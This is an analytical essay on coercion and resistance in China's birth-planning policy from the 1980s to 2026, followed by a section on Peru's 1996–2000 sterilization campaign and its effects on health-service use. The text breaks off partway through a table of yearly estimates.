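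The political scientist Tyrene White saw how birth quotas worked in Hua Shan, a commune of about 30,600 people on the edge of Wuhan, in Hubei province. Her 1987 paper, *Implementing the "One-Child-per-Couple" Population Program in Rural China*, reports that the commune's quota for 1982 was 13.5 births per thousand people, so a brigade (roughly a village) of 2,000 could have 27. Each birth needed a permit, which officials issued only after the baby was born so that nobody could pass a permit to another couple.

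The "women's leader" in each brigade did most of the daily work. She delivered contraceptives to people's homes, kept track of pregnancies and tried to talk women out of births the plan did not allow. If a woman refused an abortion, she called in more senior officials. In three brigades, the women's leader earned 9 to 16% less than other deputy leaders. She also had to keep living among the families she had pressured.

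Couples who broke the rule were supposed to lose 10% of their income for seven years. Of six brigades White could check, only one applied this penalty. Two charged a flat 200 yuan for a second child and three charged nothing. One pregnant woman said she would have the baby even if it cost her 500 yuan.

### Why household farming got in the way

Between 1980 and 1983 most villages divided their collective land among households. Each household had to deliver a quota of crops but could keep or sell the rest, so extra workers now directly increased a family's income.

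Sons also brought in more income than daughters. One team in Hua Shan gave everyone an equal plot for food, then divided the remaining land according to each worker's daily earnings under the collective, which had been higher for men. White estimates that a couple with two grown sons could make 1,661 yuan a year from rice, and a couple with two grown daughters 1,461 yuan, or 12% less. The gap had already been about 10% under collective farming, and the reform widened it slightly while incomes were rising.

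When researchers in Hubei asked 808 people why they wanted more children, 51% mentioned support in old age, 25% the family line and 21% labour. A daughter usually joined her husband's family when she married, and fewer than 1% of elderly villagers had a pension or a place in a retirement home.

The reform probably did more damage to birth planning by weakening the officials. Under collective farming, they could deduct a fine from a family's earnings before paying them out, but now the money went straight to the household. The village welfare funds that paid for one-child families' rewards shrank, in one brigade from 12,000 yuan in 1979 to 6,000 in 1981. Officials also had their own plots to farm and less time to visit pregnant women. Cultural Survival's *Collision Course* quotes a peasant who argued that villagers had taken responsibility for the land, so the government need not bother about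 their childbearing.

The government tried to win back some control by writing birth limits into farming contracts. In 1982 officials of the district that oversaw Hua Shan said that eleven of its communes had adopted these "dual contracts", but Hua Shan's officials had never heard of them. By 1984 district officials had admitted that the contracts only repeated the existing rewards and penalties. The government also had to change its propaganda. *China birth-control policy* (The Christian Science Monitor, August 1984) reported that the government was trying to convince peasants that better management, rather than more children, would make them rich.

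Population growth rose from 11.6 per thousand in 1979 to 14.6 in 1981 and was 14.5 in 1982. China's leaders had hoped to lower it to 5 per thousand by 1985. Peasants' defiance explains only part of the rise. In their review of the decade's population changes, *中国大陆八十年代人口自然变动反思*, Yuan and Cui (1992) attribute the rise mainly to a new marriage law, which had set off a rush of weddings, and also to household farming. A large generation was also reaching childbearing age.

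### The campaign

In November 1982 Qian Xinzhong, the head of the State Family Planning Commission, told a national meeting that the coming "propaganda month" would combine talk with action. Couples of childbearing age with two or more children were to be sterilized. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, quoted in The China Project's *'One of the most troubling social policies of modern times'*, says the plan was to sterilize one partner in every such couple and abort all unauthorized pregnancies. Third and later children still made up 24% of births in 1982, and sterilization would permanently prevent such births.

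Fourteen provinces and cities trained 1.37 million propaganda workers and more than 138,000 medical workers for the month, and the drive then continued through the year. The magazine Bitter Winter, a critic of the Chinese government, gives totals for 1983 of 20.7 million sterilizations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million IUD insertions. The sterilizations equalled about 2% of China's population. The figures don't show how many people officials forced, and some of the abortions would have taken place in any year. But there were about four times as many sterilizations as in 1982, which is hard to explain by a sudden change in what couples wanted.

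Local records show the same pattern. In Hong Guang, one of Hua Shan's brigades, doctors sterilized 113 people during an earlier drive in 1979, one person over the next three years and 52 in 1983. People evidently had the operation when a campaign reached the village, whether or not they had just finished having children. Wuhan had budgeted 600,000 yuan for all its birth planning in 1983 but spent a million on the sterilization campaign alone.

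The pressure ranged from repeated meetings, where officials berated a woman until she gave in, to teams that forced women onto trucks and took them to be sterilized or have abortions. Because local officials had quotas of operations to fill, they sterilized many women who had stopped having children years earlier and were using contraception reliably. Officials in Haryana had done much the same in 1976 when they refused to exempt couples already using birth control.

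### How villagers resisted

Many pregnant women left home until the campaign had passed or the baby was born. A woman in the mountains of Sichuan, who had six daughters and wanted a son, told interviewers that a crowd of officials had come to work on her. She listened in silence and then hid at her mother's house. She had a son and was fined 1,300 yuan, about six times the average yearly income per person in Hua Shan. She paid in cash because the officials would otherwise have taken her furniture and perhaps her roof tiles. Her sister-in-law twice drank pesticide when officials came to question her, and they stopped coming.

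Cultural Survival retells these cases from a published oral history. Chinese students in the United States also told it that underground networks helped pregnant women escape. Fleeing became easier as the government relaxed its controls on movement. By the late 1980s the Chinese press was writing about an "excess birth guerrilla corps" among migrants, and in January 1989 a news agency reported that couples were sheltering along the borders of Hunan, Hubei, Sichuan and Guizhou.

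Women may also have had IUDs removed illegally, but this is hard to document. In the district around Hua Shan, officials said that about a fifth of women with IUDs had problems such as slippage or expulsion, and a secret removal could easily have been mistaken for one of these.

Sympathetic officials could protect a family without open defiance. One of Hua Shan's women's leaders told White, "people want to have boys; what can we do?" Some parents had a baby away from home, then told local officials that it belonged to relatives and was registered elsewhere. An official who preferred not to know could accept the story, and the child went uncounted. Superiors had little reason to check, since their own bonuses depended on the same numbers. A 1988 survey found that the population had grown by 16.2 per thousand the previous year, compared with 14.4 in the official count.

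Other villagers attacked the people who enforced the rule. Reports of violence against family planning workers had appeared by 1982. White (1990), in *Postrevolutionary Mobilization In China*, cites a later newspaper report on a county in Jiangsu, where twelve towns and townships recorded 381 "incidents of revenge" against officials in eighteen months. About a third concerned family planning. Village leaders were easy targets because they rarely moved to other posts and, after the reforms, could no longer count on keeping their jobs.

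The reasons for resisting could predate the one-child rule. *Birth Planning and Popular Resistance* (2016) examines Da Fo, a village in northern China, where people connected the birth limits with the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's development campaign of 1958–61, when hunger and party rule had kept villagers from having children at all. Some villagers later took revenge on the leaders of that time. This made Da Fo's officials reluctant to enforce the strictest birth rules, and they settled on a milder local version. However, most of the evidence comes from the 1990s, so it can't show that such memories influenced Beijing in 1984.

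### The killing and abandonment of girls

The killing of baby girls is better understood as a consequence of the policy than as a protest against it, although White lists it among the ways villagers resisted. Parents who wanted their only permitted child to be a son could get another chance by killing a daughter, and they had good reason to hide it from the state.

In April 1983 the party newspaper, the People's Daily, published figures from Huaiyuan county in Anhui province. Boys normally make up a little over 51% of births, but in four of the county's communes they made up between 57.5% and 62.4%. In one brigade, eight babies were born in the first three months of 1981. The three boys were healthy, but three of the five girls had been drowned and the other two abandoned.

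Some of the newspaper's other figures need more caution. It put the share of boys at 78 to 90% in three brigades, but these figures could easily be based on a handful of births, since seven boys out of nine is 78%. It also reported that forty girls had been killed in two years in a single production team. The team White studied in Hua Shan had 163 people and would have had only three or four babies a year, so the forty cases probably came from a larger area.

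The 1990 census suggested that several million girls were missing, but many of them may have been alive. Parents hid some daughters from the authorities and gave others away. The demographers Sten Johansson and Ola Nygren estimated that Chinese families adopted half a million children in 1987, nearly three quarters of them girls.

### Central Document 7

In the spring of 1984, the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Central Document 7. It contained a report by the party members who ran the family planning commission and a statement from the Central Committee agreeing with them. White (1991) describes the document in detail in *Birth Planning Between Plan And Market*.

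The commission's leaders admitted that they had made excessive demands on local governments during the 1983 campaign. They had thought coercion unavoidable because the work was so difficult, and they wrote that where it persisted "the main responsibility is ours". Congress leaders in India, by contrast, had blamed overzealous local staff. But the document kept the birth limits. Officials were to continue promoting sterilization, on a voluntary basis and without unrealistic targets, and could no longer punish a family by destroying what it needed to farm or to live.

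The document also raised the share of couples who could have a second child from under 5% to about 10%. White's 1990 article puts the new figure at 5%, but the 1991 study that gives 10% cites the relevant page of the document and is probably right. Provinces could allow more second births as the number of third births fell. Officials called this "opening a small hole to close a large one," and it became the basis for much bigger concessions.

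| | Rural couples allowed a second child |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Under 5% |
| 1984 | About 10% |
| 1985 | 20% |
| 1986 | 50%, with couples whose only child was a girl newly eligible |
| 1988 | All couples whose only child was a girl, as national policy |

Accounts of the policy, including White's own 2016 summary, often date the exception for parents of a daughter to 1984. The table, which follows the 1991 study, shows that it came in 1986 and spread unevenly. By 1988 fourteen provinces and regions had adopted it, while six other provinces and cities had not. By mid-1989 eighteen provinces allowed one son or two children. Six more, including Guangdong and Yunnan, allowed all rural couples two. Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and most of the countryside in Jiangsu and Sichuan made only limited exceptions. Shen Guoxiang, a deputy director of the commission, even said that the government was only advocating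 one child in the cities, in an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *China Tightening Rural Population Control Program*.

The promise to stop coercion had less effect. In May 1985 leaders of a village outside Xiamen, in Fujian, ordered all women of childbearing age to report for pregnancy tests and threatened that anyone who refused would be cut off from village business. A team from the township then took the pregnant women to hospital. In less than two weeks in the spring of 1987, a "shock drive" on the island of Hainan carried out more than 8,700 procedures, about half of them tubal ligations.

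Elsewhere, enforcement became a source of income. The government had cut township budgets in 1984, and some family planning offices came to depend on fines to pay their staff, which gave officials little reason to prevent the births they fined. One village collected 10,000 yuan in four or five days, and its party secretary said this was just enough to pave a road.

### Whether resistance forced the retreat

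White wrote in 1991 that the intensity of the campaign set off a backlash and that central policy began to loosen within a year. Some of this reaction reached the leaders in letters from the public about family planning, which peaked in 1983 and had fallen by 75% by 1985, according to a 1986 government document. Document 7 called for a policy "acceptable to the peasants". In the 2016 account, White argues that leaders feared a breakdown of authority in the countryside and, to calm people, conceded that families needed a son.

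But when villagers evaded the one-child rule in 1981 and 1982 and local officials ignored the violations, Beijing responded with mass sterilization. Something besides resistance must have changed by 1984 for the leaders to give way.

In October 1983 the party began a campaign to correct its members' behaviour and improve relations with the public, which made bullying by officials harder to defend. The party's leaders were also about to extend the rural reforms through Central Document 1 of 1984, which offered farmers fifteen-year leases and was meant to reduce the fees that local governments charged them. A birth campaign that wrecked houses and drained township budgets got in the way of both aims.

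The campaign had also done much of what its planners wanted. Millions of couples with two or more children could have no more, and reported population growth fell to 11.5 per thousand in 1983. Planners had expected from the start that fewer third births would leave room for more second births. The "small hole" of 1984 therefore followed partly from this reasoning and was not only a concession to angry villagers.

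Demographers' advice probably mattered more for the later concessions. Social scientists began a heated debate about the one-child limit in 1984, and some proposed allowing every rural couple two children. In 1985, John Bongaarts and Susan Greenhalgh published an influential article arguing for an alternative to the limit. It came too late to affect Document 7 but early enough to support the wider exceptions of 1986.

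Much of the best-documented resistance also came too late to explain why the government loosened the rural limit in 1984. The Jiangsu attacks, the refuges on provincial borders and the survey that exposed false birth figures all date from the second half of the decade. They can help explain why the government didn't return to a strict limit in 1988, when critics demanded one. For 1984, the evidence is mainly the letters, the earlier reports of violence and the leaders' own statements that they were worried.

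Resistance was probably necessary for the retreat but not enough to cause it. Farmers' anger threatened rural reform, which depended on their cooperation and which the leaders wanted more than a low birth rate. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, a more conservative leadership brought back "shock attacks" against unauthorized births, although villagers disliked the limits as much as before. The political scientist Marc Blecher praised White's *China's Longest Campaign* for correcting theories that explain political change mainly from the grassroots, and these events support that correction.

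Indian voters could punish Congress in a secret ballot without going through local officials, while Chinese villagers had to complain about their local officials to Beijing, frighten them or persuade them to ignore extra births. These tactics made life easier for many families, but they also hid the extent of the opposition, because officials who ignored extra births reported success. The tactics did not bind the national leadership either. India's national government has not tried compulsory sterilization since 1977, whereas China's leaders kept the birth limits and the means of enforcing them, and could tighten them again when they worried less about the peasants' goodwill.

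## Protest in China after 1984 and distrust of the drive for more births

The concessions of the mid-1980s left China's birth limits in place, and from 1989 the leadership again enforced them more strictly. Births had risen above the planned number, the 1990 census revealed many that officials had never reported, and a large generation was about to marry. In *Chinese State Birth Planning in the 1990s and Beyond*, a study for the US immigration service, Greenhalgh and Winckler (2001) call 1989 to 1993 a period of "strong re-enforcement".

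In May 1991 the party and the cabinet ordered officials to enforce the existing national rules, which in most rural areas allowed a second child only if the first was a girl. This tightened the limit in the many places that had been letting any couple have two. Some provinces also wrote tough regulations of their own. Henan's, issued in 1990, required an IUD after the first child and the sterilization of the husband or wife after the second, according to DIRB's *One-Child Policy Update*, a briefing for Canada's refugee board. City parents who had an unauthorized second child lost 20 to 30% of both salaries for seven years.

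Most provinces launched new campaigns to abort unauthorized pregnancies and sterilize couples who already had as many children as they were allowed. A journalist who followed one team into a village in 1991 saw hundreds of women, some more than six months pregnant, waiting in hospital corridors and tents for abortions. Doctors had performed 8.7 million sterilizations in 1989, fewer than half the 1983 total but slightly more than India's in 1976–77. DIRB cites a United Nations estimate that the number then rose again, but warns that reliable data are scarce.

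### Careers and fines

During the 1980s Beijing had put most of the pressure on village officials, while their superiors in the counties and provinces cared more about economic growth. The new approach made the top party and government leaders at every level personally responsible for meeting birth targets, and doing so now counted heavily towards their bonuses and promotions. Greenhalgh and Winckler write that these leaders had to enforce the policy, or at least report that they were doing so.

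The dependence on fines created pressure in the opposite direction. White describes a county in Sichuan that used fines to cover an annual shortfall of 606,000 yuan in its birth planning budget between 1979 and 1987. Townships there kept 70% of the fines and passed the rest to higher levels of government. Elsewhere, villages sometimes kept only a fifth, although their leaders had the unpleasant job of collecting the money.

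Fines rose sharply in the early 1990s. According to Greenhalgh and Winckler, officials in some places readily allowed or even encouraged extra births so that they could collect the fines. An official who wanted both the income and a good record could take the money and leave the child off the register. Unregistered children had no right to state schooling or health care.

The results of the crackdown are hard to judge. By the official count, third and later children fell from 19% of births to 5% during the 1990s. Greenhalgh and Winckler think the decline was real but the figures may exaggerate it.

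From 1993 the leadership tried to replace campaigns with routine work. Nearly half the provinces revised their regulations in the late 1990s, and all of these reportedly dropped compulsory sterilization after a second child. But officials still had to meet birth targets and collect fines, and in some places they kept using force.

### Linyi, 2005

In the spring of 2005 Chen Guangcheng, a blind, self-taught lawyer, began recording the testimony of people in Linyi, a largely rural region of Shandong province. Many were women whom officials had forced to have abortions or sterilizations. Other activists interviewed villagers there in late May and published their findings in June as Citizens Rights Defense Network's *Violence in Enforcing Family Planning in Linyi, Shandong* (2005). Chen planned a lawsuit and told foreign journalists and diplomats what he had found. On 6 September Shandong officials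 seized him in Beijing and brought him home.

The national family planning commission soon confirmed the abuses. One of its officials announced that those responsible had lost their posts and that some were in detention. But he did not name them or describe their offences, as the CECC's *Population Planning Official Confirms Abuses in Linyi City, Shandong Province* points out. The CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, also noted that by February 2006 Guardian reporters had still found no confirmation that any local official had been punished.

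Chen's own punishment is much better documented. In August 2006 a court sentenced him to four years and three months in prison for damaging property and gathering a crowd to block traffic. According to the CECC, three of his relatives received suspended seven-month sentences, and his wife said they had been tortured in detention. The birth limits did not change. In 1984 the commission's leaders had accepted the main responsibility for coercion, but in 2005 the commission treated it as misconduct by local staff.

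### Bobai, 2007

The government of Yulin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, ordered a drive against "excess births" in Bobai, a county under its control. In March 2007 Bobai's leaders told family planning officials that their careers depended on enforcing the limits (Zenit, 2007). The county mobilized 5,896 officials. Villagers said these teams chased people through streets and fields and rounded up men and women for sterilization. *China's one-child policy spurs riots* (Los Angeles Times, 2007) includes one woman's account of a neighbour, six or seven months pregnant with twins, who had to have an abortion because she had no birth permit.

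The drive was also about money. AsiaNews' *Government and police like Japanese invaders* put the fines for an extra child at up to 30,000 yuan, or four to five years' pay in a place where people earned 500 to 600 yuan a month. A Hong Kong newspaper reported a demand of only 500 yuan, but with a threat to demolish the homes of families who did not pay within three days, according to JURIST's *28 detained for alleged roles in China riots* (2007). When families could not pay, officials took furniture and food, and AsiaNews (2007) reported that in one case police knocked a large hole in the roof.

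On the weekend of 19 May, crowds attacked government offices in six towns and burned cars. HeraldNet's *Rioting farmers detained in China* (2007) carried the state news agency's estimate of 300 to 3,000 people, a range too wide to be of much use. A witness quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Guangxi Villagers Clash With Authorities Over Family Planning Measures* (2007) thought there were between 6,000 and 10,000. On 23 May, villagers set fire to the house of a senior family planning official.

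Police detained 28 people. Reuters reported in *Riot-hit Chinese county eases family planning drive* (2007) that the county withdrew some of its harshest measures within days but kept the birth limits. County officials blamed Yulin for the drive. The news reports do not mention anyone losing a post over the seizures. In early June AsiaNews reported on prison sentences for people who had protested against the one-child policy, but it is unclear how many of the 28 went to prison.

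Riots then broke out in other parts of Guangxi. In the town of Yangmei, several thousand people ransacked the main government office. State media said the rioters wrongly believed the government was reducing its fines. Fox News put the fine for a second child at $1,300, or ten years' income for most people there. If state media were right, news of a concession in one county may have encouraged protest in the next, which would give officials a reason to make concessions quietly or not at all.

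### Feng Jianmei, 2012

On 2 June 2012, officials in Zhenping county, Shaanxi province, took a local woman, Feng Jianmei, to a hospital and forced her to have an abortion. She was seven months pregnant with her second child, and her family could not pay the 40,000 yuan the officials had demanded. A photograph of her lying beside the dead fetus spread across the Chinese internet.

This time the city government that oversaw Zhenping apologized within two weeks. By the end of the month it had dismissed the head of the county's family planning bureau and the head of the township, and disciplined several others. The family received about 70,000 yuan in compensation. Nobody went to prison for the abortion or for protesting against it, but after Feng's husband spoke to foreign reporters, a crowd gathered with banners calling the family traitors.

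The national commission sent out inspection teams, and officials repeated that late abortions were already against the rules. The birth limits again stayed the same. Feng's case probably led to punishment because millions of people had seen the photograph and there were no rioters for the government to blame instead. In Linyi most of the evidence was recorded testimony, which was easier to keep from the public.

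### Why the limits ended

In November 2013 the party announced that couples could have a second child if either partner was an only child. In October 2015 it extended the right to all couples, and in May 2021 it raised the limit to three. The government abolished the fines for extra births that summer.

By then China's leaders worried that the country had too few young people. The share of the population aged 65 or over rose from 7% in 2000 to 12.57% in 2019, according to ChinaFile's *What Should China Do about Its Aging Population?* (2021), and the working-age population had begun to shrink in the early 2010s. Some of the policy's enforcers had changed their minds. Peng Peiyun ran the family planning commission from 1988 to 1998, through the harshest years of the re-enforcement. The sociologist Wang Feng, quoted in The New York Times' *Peng Peiyun, 95, dies; official renounced China’s one-child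 policy* (2025), said she later became as adamant about abolishing the policy as she had been about carrying it out.

Resistance does not explain the timing well. It changed the rules most in the 1980s, when it helped win rural couples permission for a second child if their first was a girl. After that, the strictest limits applied to city couples, who protested less and often wanted only one child. Greenhalgh and Winckler found that by 2000 much of the public accepted birth limits as a duty, rather like paying income tax, even where people wanted more children than the rules allowed.

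Births did not jump when the leaders relaxed the rules, as they should have if the leaders had been giving way to strong demand for children. ChinaFile's *Having a Second Kid Isn’t as Simple* (2014) reported that a year after the 2013 change there had not been "even a boomlet". After the two-child rule, fertility rose slightly for a year and then fell. The scandals in Linyi and Bobai and Feng's case embarrassed the government and gave critics powerful examples, which may have made the policy easier to abandon. But the leaders had put up with such scandals for decades while they still wanted fewer births.

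### Paying people to have children

The government now pays parents 3,600 yuan a year, about $530, for each child under three. It introduced the subsidy in 2025 and stopped charging fees for the last year of kindergarten. By August 2026, more than 25 million young children had received that year's payment, according to Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026). Xinhua's *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026* (2026) reports that the programme will cost about 110 billion yuan in 2026 and that 28 of China's provinces and regions have moved to make hospital births free for patients. The government has also begun taxing condoms and other contraceptives, which had long been exempt.

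The subsidy totals 10,800 yuan over three years, about a third of the largest fine reported for an extra child in Bobai in 2007, before adjusting for inflation.

So far the payments have not raised the number of births. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026) gives the official figures.

| | Births |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 10.62 million |
| 2022 | 9.56 million |
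| 2023 | 9.02 million |
| 2024 | 9.54 million |
| 2025 | 7.92 million |

Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026) reports that births fell by 17% in 2025 and the population shrank by 3.39 million. The subsidy can hardly have affected births that year, since most of the babies were conceived before it existed. The figures for 2026 and 2027 will be a better test. In October 2026 the cabinet promised families more support with tax, housing and social security, but its stated aim was only to "stabilise" the number of births (Reuters, *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support*, 2026).

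### Anger about the past

Peng Peiyun died on 21 December 2025, shortly before her 96th birthday. State media praised her as "an outstanding leader" in work for women and children. Many people on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, responded angrily. One wrote that the lost children were waiting for her in the afterlife, and another that they would now be almost 40 and in the prime of their lives. Reuters' *China social media thrashes one-child policy after population control czar dies* also quotes a user who objected to the policy's results and did not mention force, writing that the population would not have plummeted if the policy had ended ten years earlier.

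Human Rights in China's *Peng Peiyun, Architect and Enforcer of the Murderous "One-Child Policy"* also criticized foreign obituaries for treating Peng's later support for reform as a sign of complexity.

The campaign for more births had met hostility before. Fang studied comments on 35 Weibo posts from the month after the government announced the three-child policy in 2021, and found that users considered the policy disrespectful (*Chinese Public's Responses to Three-Child Policy on Social Media*). Many users had applauded earlier news of a two-child policy, according to What's on Weibo's *From One-Child Policy to Two-Child Policy*. The end of a restriction is easier to welcome than a request to have more children, especially when the request comes from the government that used to punish people for having them.

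These posts show that the anger exists, but not how common it is. People who comment on a policy tend to feel strongly about it, and censors remove some of what they write. Someone can also resent the old campaigns and still want a baby.

### Measuring the loss of trust

Liu and Han (2023), in *Responsibility-Shifting through Delegation*, tested whether birth planning changed whom people trust, using a 2016 national survey in which people rated their trust in local officials and in neighbours from 0 to 10. In the 1980s officials enforced the birth limits themselves. From 1991 the state also recruited residents to watch one another and paid informers. In Chongqing in 2009, someone who reported a neighbour could receive 5% of the fine, roughly a month's salary.

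Their main test, a form of difference-in-differences, compares parents whose first child was a girl with parents whose first was a boy. The limit affected parents of a girl more because many still wanted a son. The sex of a first child was close to random. If enforcement damaged trust, the gap in trust between the two groups should be wider where enforcement was stricter.

The table gives the results for an increase in strictness of one standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the average. It also gives the falls in trust in standard deviations.

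| First child born | Extra fall in trust in officials, parents of girls | Extra fall in trust in neighbours, parents of girls |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 0.42 | No clear effect |
| 1991–2010 | No clear effect | 0.29 |

People seem to have blamed whoever enforced the policy. Liu and Han conclude that the government protected its own reputation by getting citizens to do some of the enforcing, but that this damaged trust between citizens. Parents of girls in the later group also became less likely to say that most people can be trusted.

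If people had been afraid to criticize officials in a survey, the older parents should have hidden their distrust as well. But the two periods are not quite comparable, because Liu and Han measure strictness differently in each. For the later period, they use the size of the fines. Few provinces have usable records of fines from the early 1980s, so for that period they use the share of couples on birth control, which includes couples who wanted it. People in provinces with stricter enforcement may also have had a stronger preference for sons, which could itself make parents of girls unhappier.

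The study covers only city households, because enforcement in the countryside was too irregular to measure this way. It leaves out villagers like those in Linyi and Bobai, who suffered some of the worst coercion.

### Distrust, cost and marriage

Liu and Han measured trust but did not measure births. The parents who lost trust in officials had their first child between 1979 and 1985 and are now too old to have more. Their distrust could lower the birth rate today only if they passed it on to their children and the children had fewer babies because of it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) noted in *The mediating role of trust in government* that little research had looked at how trust in local government affects the way parents pass fertility intentions on to their children.

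MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, lists the trauma of forced operations, unregistered children and ruinous fines among the obstacles to the drive for more births. This judgment is plausible, but it does not show how many births distrust has prevented.

The evidence for marriage is much stronger. Few Chinese women have children outside marriage, so the number of weddings in one year is a good guide to births in the next. Weddings fell by about a fifth in 2024, and births fell by 17% in 2025. Weddings recovered somewhat in 2025, when the government let couples register anywhere in the country, but 4.648 million couples married in the first nine months of 2026, nearly 10% fewer than a year earlier. On this basis, the demographer Yi Fuxian expects just over eight million births in 2026 and just over seven million in 2027, according to Easy Mandarin News' *Fewer People Are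 Getting Married in China* (2026).

Young people could be avoiding marriage partly because they distrust the state, but they have more immediate reasons. Raising a child is expensive, and employers and the government give mothers too little support. ChinaFile's *China's Birth Crisis Is a Crisis of Faith in the Future* (2025) argues that the main problem is a loss of faith in the future, which makes parenthood seem pointless even to people who could afford it. That pessimism could include distrust of the government, but it need not be related to sterilization. South Korea and Taiwan never imposed a one-child limit, yet their birth rates are as low as China's or lower. Wang Feng, quoted in Tangermann's *China Has Screwed Up Really, Really Badly* (2026), says that cash payments have had almost no effect on fertility in other countries, so the weak response to China's subsidy is not in itself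 a sign of distrust.

Apart from any effect on trust, past coercion reduces births today because parents had fewer children during the crackdown of the early 1990s, leaving fewer women now in their thirties. Many families also aborted girls in the hope of a son. In 1995 there were about 117 boys for every 100 girls among recorded births, compared with a natural ratio of about 106. Parents had hidden some of the missing girls from officials, but the rest cannot become mothers now, whatever the government offers.

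## Peru's sterilization campaign and what its disclosure did to health services

Liu and Han could measure whom Chinese parents trusted, but not whether distrust changed their behaviour. There is better evidence on behaviour from Peru, where the government ran a sterilization campaign in the late 1990s and national surveys recorded women's use of health care before and after the abuses became public.

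### The programme of 1996–2000

Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990, dissolved Congress in 1992 and came to control much of the press and the courts. After his re-election in 1995, he presented family planning as a way to reduce poverty. Many women lacked contraception. *Policy-Making, Trust and the Demand for Public Services* (Leon-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernández Bazán, 2022) reports that women with no schooling had 7.1 children on average, compared with 1.9 for those with a college education. In February 1996, the health ministry approved the National Programme of Reproductive Health and Family Planning, which offered free pills, condoms, IUDs and sterilization. In the countryside, mobile medical teams held "health festivals" where women could be sterilized. A new health law also stopped doctors in public clinics from refusing to perform a procedure.

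Fujimori followed the numbers closely. In August 1997 his health minister, Marino Costa Bauer, wrote to him that doctors had performed 64,831 sterilizations in seven months, or 43% of the year's goal of 150,000. Individual health workers also had quotas. *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2025), a judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, reproduces a notice telling staff in Huancavelica, a poor highland region, to bring in two or three patients a month each. A memo from Piura, in the north, demanded two patients from one worker in October 1997 and threatened to end the worker's contract otherwise. But three months later the deputy health minister told a newspaper that the ministry did not set goals for family planning.

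León-Ciliotta and colleagues now estimate that 260,000 women and 10,000 men were sterilized, though they gave a figure of more than 300,000 women in an earlier version of their paper. A congressional inquiry counted 314,605 women and 24,563 men. Its totals may be higher partly because its report went back to 1990. By either count, more than nine in ten of those sterilized were women, whereas in India in 1976–77 three quarters were men.

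Nobody knows how many of the women were coerced. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Seeking Justice for Women Forcibly Sterilized in Peru* states that consent was missing or incomplete in the medical records for 59% of the tubal ligations. The Ombudsman's Office, an official human rights watchdog, interviewed 56 women, and about a third felt that staff had imposed the method on them. One said that when staff gave her the anaesthetic, she thought they were taking samples for a test. These women came from cases under investigation, so they were probably treated worse than most.

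*Sterilization Policy with Incomplete Information in Peru* (Jimènez and Rendon, 2020) reports that, in a national survey, 92% of women sterilized in the mid-1990s knew the operation was permanent, but only 35% had also heard about side effects and other methods. Most of these women therefore lacked the information needed for proper consent, though that does not mean staff had threatened or deceived all of them.

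### When the abuses became known

The first complaints appeared within months. In July 1996 the ministry promised to investigate a document that offered incentives for sterilizations. In December 1997 the national newspapers La República and El Comercio published accounts from women who said staff had offered them food in return for surgery or cut their food aid if they refused. The Ombudsman's Office called for changes in January 1998. The ministry then introduced a 72-hour waiting period and two counselling sessions, but in 1999 investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights heard that forced operations were continuing.

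León-Ciliotta and colleagues date the wider disclosure to 2001. Fujimori had fled the country in November 2000 amid corruption scandals, and in September 2001 a new health minister announced an investigation. Congress set up its own inquiry, whose head filed charges against Fujimori and three of his health ministers in August 2002.

The evidence for this date is a sharp rise in articles about forced sterilization in a database of international news. No comparable digital archive of Peruvian newspapers exists for those years, and readers in Lima could have learned about the abuses in 1997. If many people already knew by 2000, the last survey before the supposed disclosure would include some of the damage, and the study would underestimate the total.

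### Districts with and without victims

The study identifies affected districts from a register of victims that the justice ministry opened in 2015. By August 2021 it listed 6,794 women from about a fifth of Peru's 1,874 districts. León-Ciliotta and colleagues combine the register with surveys of about 330,000 women between 1991 and 2017. They use difference-in-differences to compare districts with and without registered victims, before and after 2001.

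The table gives the main results from the study's final version. The two indexes each combine several survey answers and are measured in standard deviations. One covers check-ups during pregnancy, home births and help at delivery, and the other covers children's height, weight and recent illness.

| | Change after disclosure in districts with victims | Change with extra controls |
|---|---|---|
| Women using contraception (average 55%) | −4.7 points | −1.2 points, not significant |
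| Pregnancy and delivery care | −0.115 | −0.036, not significant |
| Child health | −0.051 | −0.050 |

Women in the affected districts became less likely to have check-ups during pregnancy and more likely to give birth at home, compared with women elsewhere. Their children were shorter, lighter and more often ill.

Parents also changed where they took sick children. Use of public clinics fell by 6.3 percentage points, from an average of 37%, while use of private clinics rose by 3.3 points. The share of sick children who received any professional care fell by 2.8 points, so private clinics made up for about half of the loss. Parents seem to have avoided the state's clinics rather than medical care in general.

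The campaign had concentrated on districts with high birth rates and more speakers of Quechua, the main indigenous language, and such districts might have developed differently after 2001 anyway. The last column therefore adds controls for each district's birth rate, indigenous population and employment in 1993. With these controls, the estimate for contraception shrinks by three quarters and the one for maternity care by more than two thirds, while the effect on child health keeps its size. If the researchers use the number of victims instead of whether there were any, all three effects remain significant, though the first two are still much smaller than without the controls. Disclosure probably did reduce the use of health services, but the size of the reduction is quite uncertain.

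The 2022 version of the study also reports that a 10% increase in victims reduced contraceptive use by 0.7%. But the study's formula for this gives only about 0.2%, so the comparison between districts is safer to quote.

A loss of health services is a poor explanation for the results, because the affected districts did not lose clinics, doctors or nurses relative to others. Sterilized women no longer needed contraception or maternity care, but this does not explain the results well either, since they stay the same when those women are excluded. León-Ciliotta and colleagues add that women too young to have been sterilized reacted as strongly as older ones, but the margin of error for young women is about ten times the size of the effect, so this test provides very little evidence.

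Vaccination hardly changed, unlike in the Indian studies. Children in districts with more victims were slightly less likely to have had the tuberculosis vaccine, but babies usually receive it soon after birth, so fewer clinic births could explain the difference. Polio, measles and triple antigen vaccination did not clearly fall. Peruvian parents who distrusted public clinics apparently still accepted most vaccines from them.

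### Seventeen years of effects

The next table shows the study's yearly estimates, converted to the effect in a district with 18 registered victims, the average among districts that had any. Each figure is a difference from 2000, the year of the last survey before disclosure.

| | Contraceptive use | Pregnancy and delivery care | Child health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | +0.4 points | +0.09 | −0.03 |
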